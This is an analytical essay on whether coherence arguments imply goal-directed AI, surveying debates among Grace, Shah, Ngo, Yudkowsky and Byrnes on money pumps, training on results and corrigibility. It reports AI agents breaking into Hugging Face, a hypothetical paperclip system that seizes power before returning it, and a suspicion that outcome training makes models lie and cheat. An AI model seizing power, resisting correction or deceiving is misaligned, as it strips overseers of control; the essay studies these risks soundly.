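Shah's robot has no preferences for its twitching to frustrate. Grace considers a system that does have preferences and serves them badly. In her example, a program called Assistant-Bot arranges a gym membership for its user in three steps:

1. It offers to buy a membership for $5 a week.
2. It agrees to pay $7 a week instead, for a membership that adds morning classes.
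3. It accepts a discount of $1 a week in return for using the gym only in the evening.

The user ends up paying $6 a week. He can't go to the morning classes, and he can't use the gym during the day, which he could have done for $5.

Someone who saw only these three steps could still call them coherent, like the flights to Paris and back. Grace suggests that Assistant-Bot might want this exact sequence, or like agreeing to things, or that it might rather keep talking to the gym's sales program than end the conversation. She also suggests that it might prefer prices whose prime factors have a larger sum. We can check an excuse that names a particular reason, and this last one covers the upgrade from 5 to 7 but not the discount, since 6 is 2 × 3 and its factors add up to only 5.

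### Looking inside the assistant

Suppose none of these excuses is true. Assistant-Bot just prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but it weights these preferences differently in different comparisons. Let *c* be the weekly value in dollars of the morning classes, and *d* that of daytime access to the gym. The upgrade makes sense only if *c* is more than 2, and the discount only if *c* + *d* is less than 1. Since *d* is not negative, no fixed values fit both choices.

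Grace argues that coherence arguments apply to behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. If Assistant-Bot prefers money to nothing, and its way of choosing gives money away for nothing, it has a reason to choose differently. It still has that reason even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits the three steps.

She describes two parked cars, with a couple in each, to show that preferences can differ even when behaviour does not. One couple enjoy sitting in their car. The other couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

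Ngo replies in the discussion of Grace's essay that she hasn't explained what an internal preference is. Grace says in a footnote that something seems to count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo thinks this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's original objection applies again. Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points reach zero. Health points have something to do with health, and we could prove theorems about them, but we don't know what they would be in a human body.

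Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors should use something like health points to prioritize patients. Ngo agreed that this could help doctors prioritize, but he thought that someone who designed an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible would lose sight of cells, tissues and metabolism. He thought people make a similar mistake when they design AI systems by reasoning about utilities instead of concepts, instincts and desires.

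Ngo is right that Grace has no general definition, but we don't need one here. We could offer Assistant-Bot a direct choice between the finished package, evenings only for $6, and the $5 membership. If it chose the $5 membership, that would be good evidence that it had wasted the extra dollar by its own standards. We would still be relying on behaviour, and someone determined to defend the program could say that it values the $6 package only when it gets there in three steps. But that is a claim about how the program works, so its engineers could check it by looking for something in the program that makes the steps matter.

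### From less waste to more goals

Grace's larger claim is that pressure to become coherent is also pressure to become goal-directed in Shah's sense. The pressure may come from the agent itself, from the people or processes that shape it, or from competition with more coherent agents. She focuses on an agent that corrects itself and expects the other cases to be similar.

Her argument begins with the guess that an agent will usually change as little as it needs to in order to become coherent. Suppose an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls. It could become coherent by valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones, by wanting a particular sequence of red and blue purchases, or by wanting something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. The first is more likely because only it is close to the agent's original preferences.

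She then argues that waste makes an agent less effective. Two people who want to go to different places and keep changing drivers won't get far in any direction. A company that rotates between three chief executives who disagree about everything will spend much of its effort undoing its own policies. An agent that keeps roughly the same concerns but wastes less will pursue them more forcefully. So Grace expects few agents to reform themselves into something like the twitching robot, especially if they start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

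The example of the balls shows a gap in this argument. An agent with a range of acceptable prices can avoid waste by settling on twelve, but it can also avoid waste by keeping the range and following the same rule as the collector with the egg and the album. It then still has no single exchange rate. Reducing waste therefore doesn't require complete preferences, although settling on a price may be the easier change to make.

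Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. She points out that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since few people ever meet a dealer who can exploit those choices, so the habit may have done our ancestors very little harm. She also mentions that some pressures may favour apparent incoherence, such as hypocrisy, which can benefit a social animal.

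Shah answered that Grace had mistaken his target, which was the inference from intelligence to goals. He thought her argument worked if we assume that an agent cares about things and that these things are fairly simple, but he found it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model, cared about anything. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly, or being drawn towards some outcomes at least some of the time, and having them strongly, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She argued that coherence might push an agent from weak goals to strong ones, but would not give goals to an agent that had none. Shah agreed that this argument made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be.

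Grace wrote in a summary for AI Impacts, which Shah approved, that coherence arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, in systems that are already minimally goal-directed. Rob Bensinger suggested that Shah change "imply" to "entail" in the title of his essay, because people often use "imply" for what is merely probable. The essay is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

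### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to reform?

Grace says in a footnote that she isn't sure a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. Elsewhere she explained this doubt with the example of someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. He can trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and lose a dollar without minding either trade. If he makes the trades in reverse, he gains a dollar. By repeating them, he can reach any sum of money through trades he doesn't mind. So in a sense he is indifferent between all these sums, and losing a dollar is no worse for him than keeping it.

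From this position, he can say that becoming more coherent would be better, but he can just as well say the same of becoming less coherent. Grace adds that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think of themselves as indifferent to everything, and seem to become more coherent with time. She asks for an argument that would explain this and also apply to artificial minds unlike ours.

If the man also prefers $2 to $1 when he compares them directly, that preference gives him a reason to stop the trades. But his two valuations of the apple are also his own, and the pattern doesn't show which of the three attitudes he should give up. Someone who agrees with Gustafsson can say that the man's attitudes are faulty as a set, even if the man has no reason of his own to change any particular one. That criticism doesn't imply that he will change his attitudes.

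The prediction is more likely to hold for Assistant-Bot, because its user has no such confusion about money. He will see that he is paying a dollar more for less, and he may complain or choose another assistant. His preferences then put pressure on the program to change, whether or not the program itself has any reason to.

Grace gives another example, in which an assistant is perfectly coherent but still faces this kind of pressure. You refuse to buy a red ball for $13, and your assistant then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday and the assistant values red balls more on Tuesdays. The assistant has not failed by its own standards, but you and it could have done better together, so you have a reason to change it. We can't infer that a system was irrational from the fact that someone corrected it.

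### Training that grades results

In 2026, Yudkowsky defended a version of the pressure argument in a comment under Shah's essay. He grants that in theory an agent could have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it trades apples, bananas and cherries in a circle. But he argues that training in an arbitrary environment would "crush out infinite preferences over histories like that". In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives scores, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the scores depend on later results, going in circles usually loses something and so lowers the score. He thinks natural selection has done something similar to animals, which is why most of them behave in daily life as if their desires were ranked.

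Yudkowsky cites a real-world example, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry out such an attack.

The attack is good evidence that training can produce agents that keep working towards a result over many steps, but weaker evidence about what else those agents care about. An agent can care about some aspects of how it reaches a result and still break into a computer, just as the traveller can want a day in Paris and still catch her flight home.

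Suppose two agents each start with an apple and a hundred cents, and a grader scores them on what they have at the end. One refuses every swap and finishes with a hundred cents, while the other makes the three swaps at a cent each and finishes with ninety-seven. Training will favour the first agent's habits. But if the swaps were free, both agents would get the same score, and training would favour neither.

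The grader also doesn't distinguish an agent that was money-pumped from one that enjoyed the swaps. If it counted only a person's final location and money, it would score a traveller who stayed at home higher than one who spent $400 on a day in Paris, even though the trip was rational. So training on results may well make circular histories rare, but it does this by penalizing their cost, and it would remove some preferences that have nothing wrong with them.

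### What counts as a coherence argument

Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the argument for danger has two parts:

- The agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that we still have to supply.
- If a very capable agent cares about outcomes, it will do alarming things such as gathering power.

According to this commenter, Shah showed only that we can't leave out the first part. A very capable agent might want to take random actions without looking ahead, and that desire wouldn't lead it to gather power. The commenter accepts training on results as a legitimate way to supply the missing reason, and says that developers already train systems this way. But this reason is a prediction about what developers will do, and no coherence theorem proves it.

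Part of the dispute that followed was about words. One participant said that "coherence arguments" covers a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training, and that many of these do give reason to expect goal-directed behaviour. The participant added that anyone who wants to narrow the term should offer another name for the wider group. The commenter who had divided the argument in two replied that people have always used the term for the claim that agents who are good at reaching outcomes will act like utility maximizers, not for predictions about how companies will train their systems.

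The commenter also argued that widening the definition wouldn't help. If "coherent" means satisfying your own preferences well, an agent can be coherent without caring about future outcomes. If it means bringing about future outcomes effectively, then coherent agents do pursue outcomes, but only by definition. This seems right, so under either definition we need evidence about the training to show that the agent cares about outcomes.

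To show how much depends on this premise, the commenter imagined a class of pupils trading in a pretend stock market. The pupils all want to make the displayed prices match numbers they find funny, such as 67 or 666, and none of them cares about finishing with a lot of pretend money. They will therefore pass up many easy profits.

The other participant answered that pupils who trade for funny numbers will soon run out of money, and that those who trade coherently will then dominate the market. Suppose a pupil starts with $700 and keeps buying a share for $67 and reselling it for $60, losing $7 each time. After 91 rounds she has $63 left and can't afford another share, so she no longer affects the price.

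This answer assumes that somebody in the class trades differently. If all the pupils trade the same way, the money one pupil loses goes to another, who spends it at more funny prices. The participant who gave the answer thinks random variation would be enough, because pupils who happened to lose less would gradually gain more influence. That is plausible in a long-running market where people need money to keep trading, but it might not happen in a single lesson.

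The pupil who has $63 left may have had exactly the afternoon she wanted. She lost her influence over prices, but she made a mistake only if she would rather have kept the money. The market selects for pupils who keep their money, so they will still be trading at the end, but that doesn't show that they were rational or that the others weren't.

### Caring about how things go

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, distinguishes preferences about the future state of the world from other preferences. An agent with the first kind chooses between courses of action by comparing how the world will be after each is finished, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes originally called these "preferences over trajectories", but changed the wording because it confused readers.

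His distinction differs from the one between single states and whole histories. In the discussion of his essay, he explains that an agent that cares what the universe is like in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still has preferences purely about the future, as long as it has finished acting before both dates. The traveller who wants to be in Paris on Tuesday and at home on Wednesday doesn't have purely future preferences, because Tuesday is part of her trip, even if the value of the trip is the sum of its days.

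Byrnes is interested in corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. He imagines a system that rates each plan by how well it fits each of two ideas: that there will eventually be lots of paperclips, and that human beings will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because, if the second idea were only that people will end up in control, the system's best plan might be to lock them up somewhere safe, take as much power as possible, and hand it over later.

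Suppose a system can follow one of three plans, and people are in control at the end of each. One way to value the plans is to count the paperclips. Another is to count the paperclips and subtract 100 if people lose control at any time.

| Plan | Paperclips | People lose control on the way | Value by paperclips alone | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build slowly | 50 | No | 50 | 50 |
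| Seize power, then return it | 90 | Yes | 90 | −10 |
| Build almost nothing | 10 | No | 10 | 10 |

Both columns give a complete and transitive ranking, so neither system's ranking of these plans exposes it to a money pump. The rankings differ on whether to seize power, and coherence gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But a grader that checked only how many paperclips there were at the end and who was in control would give its highest score to seizing power. Training on those scores, if it worked as intended, would favour the preferences in the fourth column over those in the fifth.

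### Objections to Byrnes

One reader pointed out that earlier research on corrigibility had not been limited to preferences about future states. One paper assigned utilities to complete histories (an action, an observation, then a second action), and a different paper gave a reward at every step. Byrnes thanked the reader for the correction but maintained that Yudkowsky and others still expected powerful systems to care only about the long-term future.

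In a longer exchange from about 2025, a critic objected that the proposal was too abstract to assess, and said Byrnes should describe a simple environment and write down a utility function for "the humans remain in control". The critic argued that if the idea was incoherent, the part of the system that applied it might be money-pumped, and the paperclip goal would then determine the long-run outcome. Byrnes answered that people act on ideas such as "going to the football game", which include what happens on the way, although nobody can define them mathematically. He also said he had only been rebutting an argument that this kind of research must fail, and had not claimed to have a plan that would work.

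Even if the system with the penalty had a vague idea of control, and was unsure whether people were in control during some plan, it could still rank all its plans without a cycle. A dealer could exploit it only if its judgement shifted from one comparison to the next, as Assistant-Bot's did. The critic is right, however, that we can't tell whether this would happen until someone describes the system in more detail. Byrnes later said he had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research.

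Other critics worried that such preferences might not last. An AI system that wants more human lives has a reason to build successors that want the same, but a system that only objects to committing murder itself may have no reason to give its successor that objection. Similarly, a person who is disgusted by picking up insects may be happy to let someone else do it, or even to lose the disgust if it gets in the way.

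Byrnes replied that a system can want the world to keep some property continuously, such as people being in control. This desire doesn't refer to the system's own acts, so the system has the same reason to pass it on as it would a desire for more lives. The desire still isn't purely about the distant future, since a plan that interrupts people's control doesn't satisfy it, even if the plan later restores that control. The reply shows that the worry applies to preferences about one's own acts, but not to every preference about how things go.

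Critics also disputed whether Yudkowsky had made the assumption that Byrnes attributed to him. One noted that *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* allows a person to value the comfortable feeling of certainty while making a decision. Yudkowsky says there that this is not mathematically improper, but warns that it may be a poor reason when lives or millions of dollars are at stake. His warning is an objection to the person's priorities and does not show that their preferences are inconsistent. Byrnes remained unconvinced about Yudkowsky's view but added a caveat to a later essay that made the same claim.

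### What else shapes a trained system

Before developers train a language model on results, it learns to predict text that people have written, and Byrnes stresses in *Foom & Doom 2* that most of its abilities come from this first stage. In his invented example, a model might produce a correct version of a difficult proof 0.1% of the time after this stage, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training on answers that a program can check. The last stage raises the success rate most, but the model could already find the proof occasionally, and Byrnes thinks that later training mostly strengthens some existing patterns over others.

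If Byrnes is right, a model may also pick up human patterns of caring about how things happen. People write about keeping promises, taking turns and refusing to cheat, not only about getting what they want. Training on checkable answers might weaken these patterns where they lower the score. Byrnes says this training "selects on competence", and he suspects it also makes models more willing to lie and cheat. He expects the balance to shift further if this kind of training grows, and further still in future AI that learns without imitating people.

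Selection can also favour preferences about one's own conduct. In a discussion of such preferences, one commenter observed that many people prefer not to lie even when they are confident that lying would help them and go undetected. The commenter expects agents who deal with one another to face pressure to have strong preferences of this kind and to make them visible. An agent known to dislike lying may get offers that others don't. A grader that measured results over many such dealings could therefore favour an agent that cares about more than results.
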